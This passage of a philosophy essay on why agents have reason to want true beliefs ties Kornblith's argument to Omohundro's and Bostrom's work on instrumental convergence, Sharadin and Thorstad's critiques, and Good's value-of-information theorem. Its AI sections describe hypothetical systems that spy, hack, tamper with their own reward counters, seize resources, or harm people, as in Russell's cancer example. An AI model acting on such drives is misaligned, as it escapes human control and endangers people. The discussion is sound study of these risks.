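McGrath thinks that Kornblith conflated the question of why anyone should care about having true beliefs in general with the question of why a piece of evidence gives someone a reason to believe a particular thing now. Sometimes an answer to the first sort of question also answers the second. If a man parks illegally where his car is in nobody's way, the law arguably gives him a reason not to park there only because he has a reason to care about obeying the law. But a tiger's being dangerous is a reason to fear it, whether or not we have a reason to want to fear dangerous things. McGrath believes that evidence is similarly a reason to believe something, whether or not we have a reason to care about having true beliefs.

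The examples of the filmgoer and the idle fact damage Kornblith's answer to the second question but do little damage to his answer to the first. Max wants to stay ignorant of an episode's ending for one day, and to do that he needs accurate beliefs about when the episode is on, which channel is showing it and which colleagues to avoid. If he were bad at forming true beliefs, he would find it harder to avoid learning the ending.

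Before Max hears the news, his wish also gives him ordinary reasons to wear headphones, stay off the internet or interrupt his colleague. Once he has heard it, his wish can no longer help him avoid it, and it doesn't seem to bear on whether the news is true. Kelly, in *Online Papers*, describes good theoretical reasoning as a "hybrid virtue" that requires sensitivity to two very different kinds of reasons. On this view, a person's goals can determine what he tries to find out, but his evidence determines what he should conclude.

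The same gap between a goal and a single belief appears even when the goal is truth, so it doesn't arise only because people want other things. McGrath mentions cases in which believing one thing against the evidence would lead a person to more true beliefs later. That belief would serve the person's general goal but would still be unjustified.

### A fact may matter later

Schroeder replies by rejecting the second step and finding a goal that the belief does serve. Müller and Díaz give his example of Mary, who wants a new pair of shoes. Because beliefs are connected, a mistake about how many moons Jupiter has could lead her to other mistakes, which could eventually make it harder for her to get the shoes. There is always some chance that a truth will matter, and Schroeder thinks any such chance gives her a reason to believe it.

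On Schroeder's reply, Max might need to know about the character's death before the evening. Willoughby imagines that someone Max is in love with wants to talk about it, or that a radio station makes it a question in a competition. These things could happen, but the reply works best when a belief does no harm, as with the moons of Jupiter. Believing his colleague would spoil Max's evening. A small chance of winning a radio competition gives him some reason to believe the news, but his plans for the evening give him a much stronger reason not to. On balance, his goals still give him more reason not to believe the news, even though the evidence requires him to believe it.

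Willoughby mainly objects that reasons this easy to come by are everywhere. There is also some chance that believing against the evidence will help Max, which by the same standard gives him a reason to do so. Nobody who reads the case judges that he has one. Schroeder therefore has to explain why people notice one of these reasons and overlook the other. He answers, roughly, that reasons that come with the task of believing count for more than other reasons. Willoughby replies that if the task supplies reasons, Max already has them, and the ones that are so easy to come by add nothing.

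This objection seems stronger against Schroeder's explanation of our judgments than against the claim that the reasons exist. A seemingly irrelevant fact may turn out to matter, which is part of why accurate minds are useful. But the chance of this is usually tiny, so it does not explain well why we seem so firmly bound to follow the evidence.

### The aims of a group

Another reply appeals to a goal other than Max's own. Michelle Dyke argued in 2020 that epistemic reasons come from the aims of social groups. As Müller and Díaz explain, she holds that a group with epistemic aims uses norms to guide its members towards those aims, and that each member has reason to follow the norms whatever he wants. Michael Hannon and Elise Woodard also take a social approach.

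Max's office would work badly if people didn't accept reliable reports from one another, so the group has a clear reason to want a norm of accepting them. It is less clear what the group gains when Max believes this particular report about a fictional character. The norm is useful to the group as a policy, which again raises McGrath's question of how much of a policy's usefulness carries over to a single case.

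Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, objects that Dyke hasn't explained how a group's aims become reasons for its members. Belonging to a community that pursues sexist ends gives a person no reason to pursue them. Dyke can't answer that the members share the aim or endorse the group, because she designed the view for people who don't.

Grimm has a related proposal that relies on other people's practical goals. He thinks we are obliged to preserve anything we have that could be useful to others, including information. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* objects that we would then be obliged not to crumple a random piece of paper in case somebody needed a smooth one.

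### Useful almost everywhere

Willoughby is an instrumentalist, but he thinks it was a mistake to look for a goal that every true belief serves. Most tools are useless in some situations, as a screwdriver is for making espresso. It would be astonishing if respecting evidence were useful in every possible case, and he sees no need for instrumentalists to claim that it is.

In his 2022 paper, Willoughby compares true belief to health. A few people value health for its own sake, but almost everyone has reason to be healthy, because health helps with careers, friendships, sport and nearly everything else. Willoughby calls health an embedded goal, meaning that achieving it promotes many of a person's other goals. A person can have an embedded goal without having thought of it. For example, a child who wants to win his first game of chess has the embedded goal of castling early, even if he has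 never heard of castling.

Some embedded goals are more widespread than others. Making money is useful to most people today but would have been no use to a prehistoric toolmaker, whereas gathering resources would have helped her and almost any other creature with goals. Willoughby thinks respecting evidence is among the most deeply embedded goals, and he lists at least six overlapping ways in which it helps, from finding food to winning other people's trust. He still allows exceptions, such as someone in extreme and permanent pain who wants only for it to end, and who may therefore have no reason to be healthy.

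Willoughby has two answers about the filmgoer. The first is that if Max is an ordinary person, believing his colleague does serve some of his goals, because the colleague would feel hurt if Max refused and might lose respect for him. This isn't quite convincing, since Max could spare his colleague's feelings by nodding. Willoughby thinks most people can't keep up a pretence, but Max would only have to keep this one up until the evening.

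The second answer is about an idealized Max, whose only goal is to believe that the character is alive. Willoughby accepts that this Max has no epistemic reason to believe his colleague. If Max ignores the evidence, he is neither epistemically rational nor epistemically irrational, and he is rational in the practical sense. Willoughby thinks the contrary judgment comes from a good rule of thumb. Evidence gives reasons to almost every real person almost all the time, so we treat it as if it always did. Similarly, we tell people to eat vegetables without adding "if you want to be healthy". We go wrong by following the rule only when we judge agents unlike anyone we will ever meet, and in those cases the mistake is harmless.

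Sharadin (2016), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, had already rejected two strategies for showing that this reason is universal. Willoughby credits him with a similar explanation of the judgments. Christopher Cowie (2014) and Steglich-Petersen reply instead that the relevant aims are those a person should have, whatever aims he actually has. On Steglich-Petersen's view, evidence only permits a belief, and a person ought to form it if he also has practical reasons to find out the truth. Someone about to treat a lawn with chemicals has reason to find out whether they harm the environment, so evidence that they do gives him a reason to believe it.

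This view handles the filmgoer better than most of the others. Max has practical reasons not to find out what happens, so he isn't obliged to form a belief about it. But his evidence permits only the belief that the character dies, so he would still be wrong to conclude that she lives. However, defenders of the view must explain what makes an aim one that we should have. If they appeal to our desires, the original problem returns, and if they appeal to something else, they lose the simplicity that attracted Kornblith to desire.

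One can also accept the judgment about Max but deny that it matters much. Barry Maguire and Jack Woods distinguish authoritative reasons, which bear on what someone ought to do all things considered, from reasons that bear only on whether he meets a standard. Castling early may be correct by the standards of chess but wrong for someone teaching a beginner. On this view, it is epistemically correct for Max to believe his colleague, although he may have no authoritative reason to do so. Willoughby (2023) replies that anyone can invent a standard, even one by which we should all now be hopping on one leg, so something else must explain why we take the epistemic standard so seriously. He thinks we do so because it is useful.

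### What people say about the cases

Most of this debate relies on what philosophers say about the cases. Müller and Díaz instead ran two online surveys of Americans. Each participant read one of three stories about a person who comes across a fact she has no interest in. In one, a reliable friend tells Nancy that the official state drink of Delaware is milk. In another, Francine walks past a sign saying that the Wagner family gave a tree to the city.

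In the first survey, 109 of 189 participants rejected at least one of the conditions that Kelly's cases stipulate, as did 174 of 301 in the second. The most common reason was that the person would prefer a true belief to a false one, even about something so trivial. Some also said that a true belief would serve other goals she had. Müller and Díaz set aside people who rejected the other conditions but kept this last group, since many instrumentalists would agree with them.

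The remaining participants tended to share Kelly's verdict. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, their average agreement that the person ought to believe the fact was 5.50 in the first survey and 5.63 in the second. They also rated statements representing the different theories, in a questionnaire on which Kelly, Kornblith and Dyke had all commented. The table gives the average agreement with each statement and its correlation with the verdict that the person ought to believe the fact.

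| Idea behind the statement | First survey: agreement | First survey: correlation | Second survey: agreement | Second survey: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She should prefer to follow the available information | 4.99 | 0.55 | 4.70 | 0.39 |
| Her community or group benefits from or values this | 5.69 | 0.37 | 4.05 | 0.14 |
| Ignoring information can lead to bad decisions later (Kornblith) | 4.32 | 0.05 | not asked | not asked |
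| Ignoring information can lead to other false beliefs (Schroeder) | 3.93 | 0.13 | not asked | not asked |
| She ought to follow it whatever anyone prefers | 4.39 | 0.38 | 4.82 | 0.27 |

When Müller and Díaz analyzed all the statements together, only the first idea in the table still predicted the verdict. They conclude that ordinary people's judgments best fit Cowie and Steglich-Petersen's view. But a participant could agree that Nancy should prefer to follow her information simply because he thinks everyone ought to, with no practical purpose in mind. Müller and Díaz consider this unlikely, partly because participants agreed less with the statement that it is a plain fact that she ought to follow the information. That was true in the first survey, but in the second they agreed with it slightly more.

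People who thought that Nancy ought to believe her friend were hardly more likely than others to agree with the statement that represents Kornblith's argument, that ignoring information leads to bad decisions. This suggests that people don't have usefulness in mind when they judge such cases. Usefulness could still help explain why the norm exists, since people can follow a useful rule without thinking about its use. The surveys covered only facts that the person doesn't care about, and Müller and Díaz suggest that people might judge differently about someone like Max, who has a reason to stay ignorant.

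### How far such judgments can be trusted

Willoughby argues that the judgments carry less weight as the case gets stranger. To be sure that truth serves none of Max's goals, one has to take away his interest in his colleagues, his career and his future, and perhaps add a god who cancels every side effect. Few people have practice in judging agents like that. Willoughby's own example is a brain that forms by chance in an empty void and has no goals. He is inclined, though not strongly, to say that no norm binds it, and Kornblith's norm wouldn't bind it either.

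Instrumentalists who say that respecting evidence is useful in every possible case need these judgments more than Kelly does. Their claim is unlikely to begin with, because hardly anything is useful in every case, and the judgments are almost the only evidence for it. Kelly's claim that epistemic reasons don't come from usefulness is less surprising, so weaker evidence could support it. But Willoughby thinks Kelly's claim would involve a strange coincidence, in which people learned to respect evidence because doing so was useful, and evidence then turned out to have an authority unrelated to its usefulness.

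The case of the cat on the bookshelf is harder to dismiss because it is an everyday event, and in such events evidence seems to give us strong reasons that don't depend on our goals. Willoughby can explain this impression as the way a useful rule of thumb would feel, while McGrath can say the impression is correct. More cases like this won't settle the disagreement, since both of them predict the same judgments.

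The doomed flight refutes the claim that true beliefs always help, because one clear counterexample is enough. But the usefulness premise is about an agent's chances, so testing it requires knowing how common such cases are among all the choices an agent makes. The story provides no evidence about that, because whoever writes the thought experiment decides in advance that the plane will crash.

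## The AI version of the argument and the premise both share

How often true beliefs fail to serve an agent's desires depends on which agents, goals and situations one counts. Kornblith was thinking of people, whose lives are fairly familiar, while writers on advanced AI have to think about agents that nobody has built yet and whose goals nobody knows. Omohundro and Bostrom have argued that most such agents would still want to know more and reason better.

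### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He expects sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He begins with the systems' drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves.

Omohundro explained the idea at a conference in March 2008 with the example of a robot that plays chess. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however its engineers built it. Some of the robot's possible actions would change its own software or hardware. If it finds a faster algorithm or a way to learn more quickly, it will play better chess from then on, so it has a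 strong reason to look for such changes. But a bad change would also last. If the robot accidentally altered its own goal while rewriting its code, it might never try to win at chess again, so it also has reason to understand itself in detail before it changes anything.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) extends this reasoning to information about the outside world. The robot's goal is now to win as many games as possible against good players. Chess books and tutors would help, so it would want money to pay for them. More generally, he expects such systems to get information by trading, spying, breaking into other systems and using better sensors, and to guard against deception. Knowledge isn't part of the robot's goal, but the robot has the same reason to learn about chess that Kornblith's buyer has to learn about toasters.

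Omohundro also argues from consistency. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He could drive in circles, using up time and fuel without improving his situation by his own standards. According to a theorem from economics, an agent can rule out such losses only by behaving as if it had a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the agent wants it, and a set of probabilities that it revises by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Competitors in markets and in nature put pressure only on the inconsistencies they are currently exploiting. Omohundro thinks that a system able to examine itself would remove every inconsistency that anyone could exploit, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

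An agent of this kind keeps what it wants separate from what it expects to happen. Kornblith called for much the same separation when he said that the standards for judging our minds must be insulated from most of our values. But a robot could satisfy the theorem, and so be consistent, yet begin with absurd probabilities, such as near certainty that its opponents can read its thoughts. Even if it revised them correctly, it might lose for a long time. Its only reason to be accurate is the one given by the usefulness premise, that accurate beliefs help it win more games.

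In one of Omohundro's examples, the robot has no use for an accurate record of its wins. It might contain a register that counts the games it has won. If its engineers gave it the goal of making that number as large as possible, it would do best to stop playing and increase the number directly. The record would then be false, and the robot would have no reason to correct it. Omohundro compares this to rats with wires in their pleasure centres, which pressed a button and refused food. The robot would still need accurate beliefs about its own circuits to reach the register, just as Max needs to know which colleagues to avoid if he wants to remain ignorant. Omohundro thinks the problem disappears if engineers define the goal by what happens in the world.

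### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credits Omohundro with pioneering the idea but writes of instrumental reasons and goals instead of "drives", because he thinks "drive" suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People wouldn't normally say that taxpayers have a drive to file their returns, for example. Taxpayers file them to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want.

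Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. He therefore rejects the assumption that a very intelligent system would care about the same things as wise people. Such a system might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or about calculating the decimals of pi. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

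Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so even a highly intelligent agent in his sense might not work out what is worth wanting. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, this man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

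The orthogonality thesis has the same role in Bostrom's argument as the remark that "some of us are quite strange" has in Kornblith's. Neither philosopher can rely on a goal that all agents share, so both look for something that would help with almost any goal. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five of these convergent instrumental goals: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

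He argues that many kinds of intelligent agent would seek cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning tends to improve an agent's decisions and so makes it more likely to achieve its final goals. For similar reasons, he expects them to value many kinds of information. His definition of intelligence includes skill at prediction, so a more intelligent agent will, almost by definition, choose better, other things being equal. It is harder to defend the claim that the improvement is usually worth the resources it takes.

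Bostrom is most confident that an agent would place a very high value on improving its own mind if it had nearly unlimited goals and were in a position to become the first superintelligence, because it could hope to shape the whole future according to its preferences. He lists several reasons why other agents might not want to know or reason better.

### When Bostrom expects knowledge not to pay

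One of these concerns inconsistent beliefs. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. A bookmaker sells it two tickets for 60p each. One pays £1 if it rains, and the other pays £1 if it doesn't. The agent thinks each price is fair, but it pays £1.20 for the pair and gets back £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call this a Dutch book and often use it to argue that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Bostrom answers that an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that never bets, has little to lose from some inconsistency. If removing the inconsistency would cost the equivalent of £5 in computing time, it would be worthwhile only if the agent expected more than 25 of these deals.

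Omohundro is more optimistic about how consistent such systems would become, although his condition about expense narrows the disagreement. The agent in the example is also inaccurate, because its two probabilities can't both be right. But if the true probability of rain is 0.5 and the agent takes an umbrella whenever it thinks the probability is above 0.3, the error doesn't change its choice.

Bostrom also points out that an agent with access to reliable experts may need little knowledge of its own. This exception is limited, because the agent still needs a few true beliefs about which experts are reliable and what their advice means.

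Learning also takes time and effort, and what an agent has learned takes up storage and processing power. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and then attaches itself permanently. After that it has less need to process information, so it digests part of its own brain.

Some agents have final goals that include not knowing certain things. A human example is Max, who wants not to know how the episode ends.

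Finally, other agents may respond to what an agent knows. Robbers are less likely to threaten a bank clerk who doesn't know the safe's combination, if they know she doesn't know it. Bostrom mentions that ignorance or a particular belief can help an agent make a credible commitment, signal something about itself, or satisfy others who care what it believes. In standard models of the value of information, free information never makes an agent's prospects worse. But he notes that these models assume that nobody else can see into the agent's mind and that knowledge has no value for its own sake.

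Bostrom says that every one of these reasons often applies to human beings. They therefore matter to Kornblith's argument as well as his own.

### The two arguments compared

| | Kornblith | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every agent that wants anything and uses beliefs to choose | Many intelligent agents, with a wide range of final goals |
| What is useful to them | A mind that reliably reaches the truth | Better reasoning and many kinds of information |
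| The step from goals to reasons | Choosing well requires accurate beliefs about the options | Better reasoning leads to better decisions, which make goals more likely to be achieved |
| Conclusion | Every such agent has a reason to want a truth-conducive mind | Many such agents will probably seek better reasoning and more information |

In both arguments, accuracy helps an agent choose, and choosing well helps it get what it wants. This is the usefulness premise, and neither author defends it at length. It is plausible only if four conditions hold:

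1. The agent acts on its beliefs.
2. It faces varied choices, or choices it can't foresee.
3. Accuracy is cheap enough.
4. The agent can't safely confine useful falsehoods to areas where they do no harm.

Kornblith assumes that agents act on their beliefs when he describes choice as a comparison of likely consequences. Omohundro builds the same assumption into his definition of an intelligent system. Bostrom is less committed to it, since he thinks it may be possible to build a highly intelligent system with nothing that clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. To apply the usefulness premise to such a system, we would have to say what counts as accuracy in it. One candidate is the accuracy of its world model, meaning its stored or implied predictions of what its environment will do in response to each action. Some theorems give conditions under which a competent agent must have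 a world model.

An agent that always faces the same choice needs only the right habit. Omohundro imagines a world that is a single line, with a reward at the far left and a punishment at the far right. An agent there does best by always moving left, which takes no senses or memory. Kornblith relies on variety when he expects a person to use the same mind for toasters and everything else she cares about. The chess robot has to deal with positions it has never seen. Bostrom says that the usefulness of a cognitive ability depends on an agent's goals and situation. His strongest case is an agent that wants to shape the whole future, and such an agent would presumably face an enormous variety of choices.

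All three authors mention the resources that accuracy requires. Kornblith includes the time that calculations take. Omohundro observes that improving software uses resources once but provides benefits for as long as the system runs. The extra accuracy was worth 2.4 to the toaster buyer in each purchase. If the effort of gaining it were equivalent to a loss of 24, she would need more than ten choices of that size to come out ahead. A system that makes millions of decisions could recover a much larger loss.

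Kornblith's argument depends most on the premise that falsehoods can't be confined, because of the mixed mind that McGrath describes. Omohundro's also depends on it to some extent, since a system would have no reason to remove a mistake that helped it and caused no trouble elsewhere. Bostrom's depends on it least, because he predicts only that agents will value many kinds of information and accepts that some will prefer ignorance.

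An AI system might be able to confine a falsehood more easily than a person could. If it could inspect and edit its own code, it could keep an accurate record in one place and use a false one only where that was useful. But it is less clear that such a system would believe the falsehood. If the accurate record guided everything important it did, one might reasonably say that the system believed the truth and had merely stored a false sentence.

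### Having a reason and acting on it

Kornblith concludes that agents have a reason to seek accurate beliefs, whereas Bostrom predicts what they will do. An agent can ignore a reason or fail to notice it. Bostrom connects the two by saying that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons. So an agent must already be fairly accurate before it will seek more accuracy, because it has to see that knowledge would help, and Kornblith's buyer with the pleasant mind couldn't see this.

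Kornblith's conclusion covers every agent that wants something. If accurate beliefs couldn't improve some agent's prospects at all, as with the idealized Max, that one case would refute the conclusion in its strict form. It would not refute Bostrom, who is writing about a wide range of agents. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on the rationality and AI discussion site LessWrong, explicitly describes convergence as a claim about most cases and suggests a threshold of roughly 90 per cent of utility functions.

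Bostrom, however, claims more about each agent he does cover. Kornblith needs only to show that an agent has some reason to want a reliable mind, even if it has a stronger reason to want something else. Bostrom's prediction comes true only if the reason is strong enough to affect what the agent does. For example, a system that counts sand might gain slightly by studying the tides but gain more by continuing to count. It would have some reason to study the tides, but it would keep counting.

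An AI system could seek useful information without being curious. An example on LessWrong is a system that wants only to make paperclips. It would estimate how many more paperclips each fact could help it make and learn the facts that were worth the effort, without any separate desire to know things. Natural selection gave humans such a desire, which is why people enjoy learning facts they will never use. The paperclip system would have no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed unless knowing this helped it make paperclips.

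### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin places Kornblith's and Bostrom's arguments in a larger family. It includes Kant's argument that people have reason to help one another because anyone may need help to achieve their goals, whatever those are. It also includes the political philosopher John Rawls's argument that people with very different life plans would all want certain basic goods. Sharadin lists epistemic instrumentalism alongside these and cites Kornblith as an example. He calls these arguments optimistic because they give agents reasons to do things that most people approve of. Bostrom's conclusion is pessimistic because an agent that wants unlimited resources might take them from us.

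These arguments all depend on the premise that some actions promote almost any goal. Sharadin thinks relying on intuition about this is unwise when the conclusion is so alarming, and he asks for a definition of "promote".

An obvious proposal is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. The baseline can't be doing nothing, because then doing nothing could never promote a goal, and sometimes it does. For example, the best way for an applicant to get a job is sometimes to stop writing to the people who are about to offer it to him.

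Another option is to compare the chance of success before and after the action. Sharadin tests this with Artie, an academic who wants tenure. His chance of getting it is 0.95 if he publishes regularly, 0.75 if he publishes sporadically and 0.001 if he never publishes. He is conscientious, so the probabilities that he will choose these plans are 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. Before he chooses, his chance of tenure is therefore

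0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

If he decides to publish sporadically, his chance falls to 0.75. On this definition he would be working against his own goal, although he would be far better off than if he published nothing.

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other specific action. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

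This affects what follows from the argument. Sharadin imagines Brett, who is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people rather than poison. Brett therefore has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but this should worry his neighbours only if they expect him to face that choice.

Sharadin thinks the argument about resources has the same weakness. Almost any agent would do better with extreme resources than with none, but few agents will have only those two options, and we could prevent that situation by giving every agent a basic income. The more worrying claim, that almost any agent would do better with extreme resources than with moderate ones, is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

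The LessWrong entry accepts much the same requirement. To show that a strategy is convergent, one has to show that nothing outside it works better for most goals. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco would get a person there, and doing nothing wouldn't, but it isn't a good strategy if someone else sells the ticket for $400. The entry argues that "acquire resources" meets this test because it is so general. Sharadin would reply that it is too general to be frightening, since acquiring a moderate amount also counts.

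Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating the decimals of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. He also distinguishes having resources from trying to get them. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not spend his life pursuing them. Trying to acquire enormous resources is difficult and can fail disastrously, so even an agent with an open-ended goal might do better by seeking fewer. This is a fair point about any particular attempt, but it is little reassurance if the agent is so capable that failure is unlikely.

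The other main account of promotion is based on fit. An action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like how it would be if the agent had achieved the goal. Suppose Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach. Each grain she counts brings the world closer to one in which she has counted them all. Becoming rich doesn't do this, because her goal has nothing to do with money. Wealth might make her more likely to finish, but that matters only on the account based on probability. Sharadin concludes that neither account supports Bostrom's alarming conclusion about resources.

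### Does the objection apply to true beliefs?

Sharadin's objection is about resources. To apply it to beliefs, we have to specify what an accurate mind is being compared with. Having an accurate mind promotes the toaster buyer's happiness compared with having a pleasant one, but not compared with having a mixed one, if a mixed mind is possible. McGrath's criticism of Kornblith therefore has the same form as Sharadin's criticism of Bostrom.

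Sharadin's point about moderate amounts applies too. A person who wants gum needs to know where the shop is and whether it is open, but not the history of the building. But Kornblith never said that everyone has reason to want as much knowledge as possible. He needs only the claim that a reliable mind is better than an unreliable one, and this seems true for far more goals than the claim that a fortune is better than a modest income. Sharadin mentions the goal of belonging to the middle class, which great wealth would defeat, but a person with that goal still needs accurate beliefs about what she earns and can afford.

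Accuracy is also harder than money to acquire in exactly the right amount. The person who wants gum knows that a dollar will be enough, but she often can't tell in advance which of her beliefs a future choice will depend on. This gives her a reason to want a mind that is reliable in general, though not a reason to investigate everything.

More knowledge can be of some use even to an agent with a modest goal. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that it has miscounted and that each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains never reach zero, so the system would go on checking for ever if checking had no downside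 and it had nothing better to do, but any fixed downside to each check would soon make it stop.

The difference between having something and pursuing it matters just as much for knowledge. It is better to know when the shop closes than not to know. But someone who made one trip to read the sign and another to buy the gum would have done better to take a dollar the first time. This limits Bostrom's prediction that agents will seek information more than it limits Kornblith's claim that they have reason to want reliable minds.

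If promotion were only a matter of fit, the usefulness premise would be hard to defend, because true beliefs would hardly ever promote a goal unless the goal was itself about beliefs. Learning when the shop closes, for example, doesn't make the world any more like one in which a person has gum. But many ordinary preparations, such as charging a phone before a long journey, would hardly ever promote goals either, and people plainly have instrumental reasons to make them. Sharadin notes that supporters of the fit account usually combine it with probability in some way. This seems right, and once they do, true beliefs can promote goals by making success more likely.

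### Useful, pursued and pursued at any cost

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. The strongest is that these agents will pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. When Bostrom states his thesis, he moves directly from the weakest claim to a prediction about what agents will pursue, and Thorstad thinks this step needs its own argument.

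His reason is that an agent usually has more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, reading a colleague's private messages might tell someone a great deal that would help her career, but most people still don't do it. The chess robot spies and breaks into computers because Omohundro gave it one goal and no others to weigh against it. Omohundro accepts this and recommends building systems with cooperative goals.

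The usefulness premise is a version of the weakest claim, so it could be true even if no AI system ever did anything extreme to learn more. But in one of the best-known stories about an AI disaster, the system does harm in pursuit of knowledge. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads all the medical literature within hours and thinks of millions of compounds that might work. To find out which ones do, it gives tumours to every living person and tests the compounds on them.

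Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was far from the best available. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused, on the ground that its purpose would be to save lives and prevent suffering. He takes this as a sign that systems trained on human language are less likely than Russell's to pursue a badly worded goal at all costs. The exchange shows that the model could recognise the competing considerations, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour, since a system that gives the right answer in conversation might still act differently when it has a task and the means to finish it.

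## Decision theory and the value of information

Kornblith and Bostrom both treat it as fairly obvious that an agent chooses better when it knows more. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved something close to this in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. He showed that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. The result holds for every utility function, whether the agent wants happiness, paperclips or an accurate count of the grains of sand on Boracay.

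The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey anticipated Good in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner. She asked why we prefer probabilities that take many data into account, a question close to Kornblith's about why we should want reliable minds.

### Good's proof

Imagine an agent that has to choose one of several acts and can make an observation first. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, set out what Good assumes about it:

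1. It always chooses an act with the highest expected utility.
2. It learns by conditionalization. When it learns that r is true, its new probability for any claim h is its old probability for h and r together, divided by its old probability for r.
3. The observation has a fixed list of possible results. Exactly one of them is true, and the agent learns which.
4. Looking is free, and it doesn't affect anything on which the success of the acts depends.

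Let a* be the act that the agent would choose without looking. Its expected utility is an average of what the agent can expect from it under each possible result, weighted by how probable that result is:

EU(a*) = Σ P(r) × EU(a* | r)

If the agent looks and sees r, it will choose whichever act is best given r. It can still choose a*, so the best act must be at least as good as a*:

max EU(a | r) ≥ EU(a* | r)

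This is true for every result, so it is also true on average:

Σ P(r) × max EU(a | r) ≥ Σ P(r) × EU(a* | r) = EU(a*)

The left-hand side is what the agent can expect if it looks first, and the right-hand side is what it can expect if it chooses straight away. The difference between them is the value of information, which therefore can't be negative.

Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. A government that wants to maximize total income can choose one tax regime for the whole country or the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't produce a lower total, because the government is free to choose the same regime everywhere.

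### Two boxes and a safe payment

Suppose a prize worth 10 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. The agent can open one box or take a safe payment worth 6. Without more information, opening a box has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent takes the payment.

Now offer it a free test that points to a box and is right with probability q, where q is at least 0.5. Opening the box that the test points to is worth 10q, and the payment is still available. The test is therefore worth

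max(10q, 6) − 6

| Test | Best choice after the test | Expected utility | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Take the payment | 6 | – |
| 60% accurate | Take the payment or open the indicated box | 6 | 0 |
| 80% accurate | Open the indicated box | 8 | 2 |
| Perfect | Open the indicated box | 10 | 4 |

A test that is right only 20 per cent of the time would be as useful as the 80 per cent one if the agent knew how accurate it was, because the agent could open the box it didn't indicate. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about a racing tip. The tipster doesn't have to be reliable, as long as the listener has some opinion about how reliable he is.

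The 60 per cent test gives the agent a better idea of where the prize is, but it is worth nothing because no result would make another choice better than taking the payment. The perfect test would also be worth nothing to an employee who opens boxes for a fixed wage and cares only about the wage, even though it would tell her exactly where the prize was. A free observation has positive value only if at least one possible result would give the agent reason to choose differently.

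Good's theorem rules out a negative value for every agent that meets his conditions, but it is compatible with a value of zero for all of them, so "never harmful" is a much weaker claim than "useful". Whether information is useful depends on the choices an agent faces, and it is more likely to be useful when those choices vary. Suppose the safe payment on each occasion is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The 60 per cent test then raises the agent's expected utility by 1 when the payment is 5 or less and by nothing otherwise, so it is worth 0.5 on average. An agent that can't foresee its choices therefore has reason to want accuracy, even though it won't help with some of them.

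### Evidence can be worth having and still mislead

The 80 per cent test points to the wrong box one time in five. The agent then learns something true, such as that the test points to the left-hand box, and as a result gets 0 when it could have had 6. Good's theorem allows for this. Ahmed and Salow stress that the theorem concerns what the agent can expect before it looks, and that the agent may in fact do worse. The theorem supports a policy of gathering evidence, just as Kornblith's premise supports having a reliable mind, but neither implies that every true belief helps. The traveller who knew when his doomed flight left is therefore not a counterexample to Good or Kornblith.

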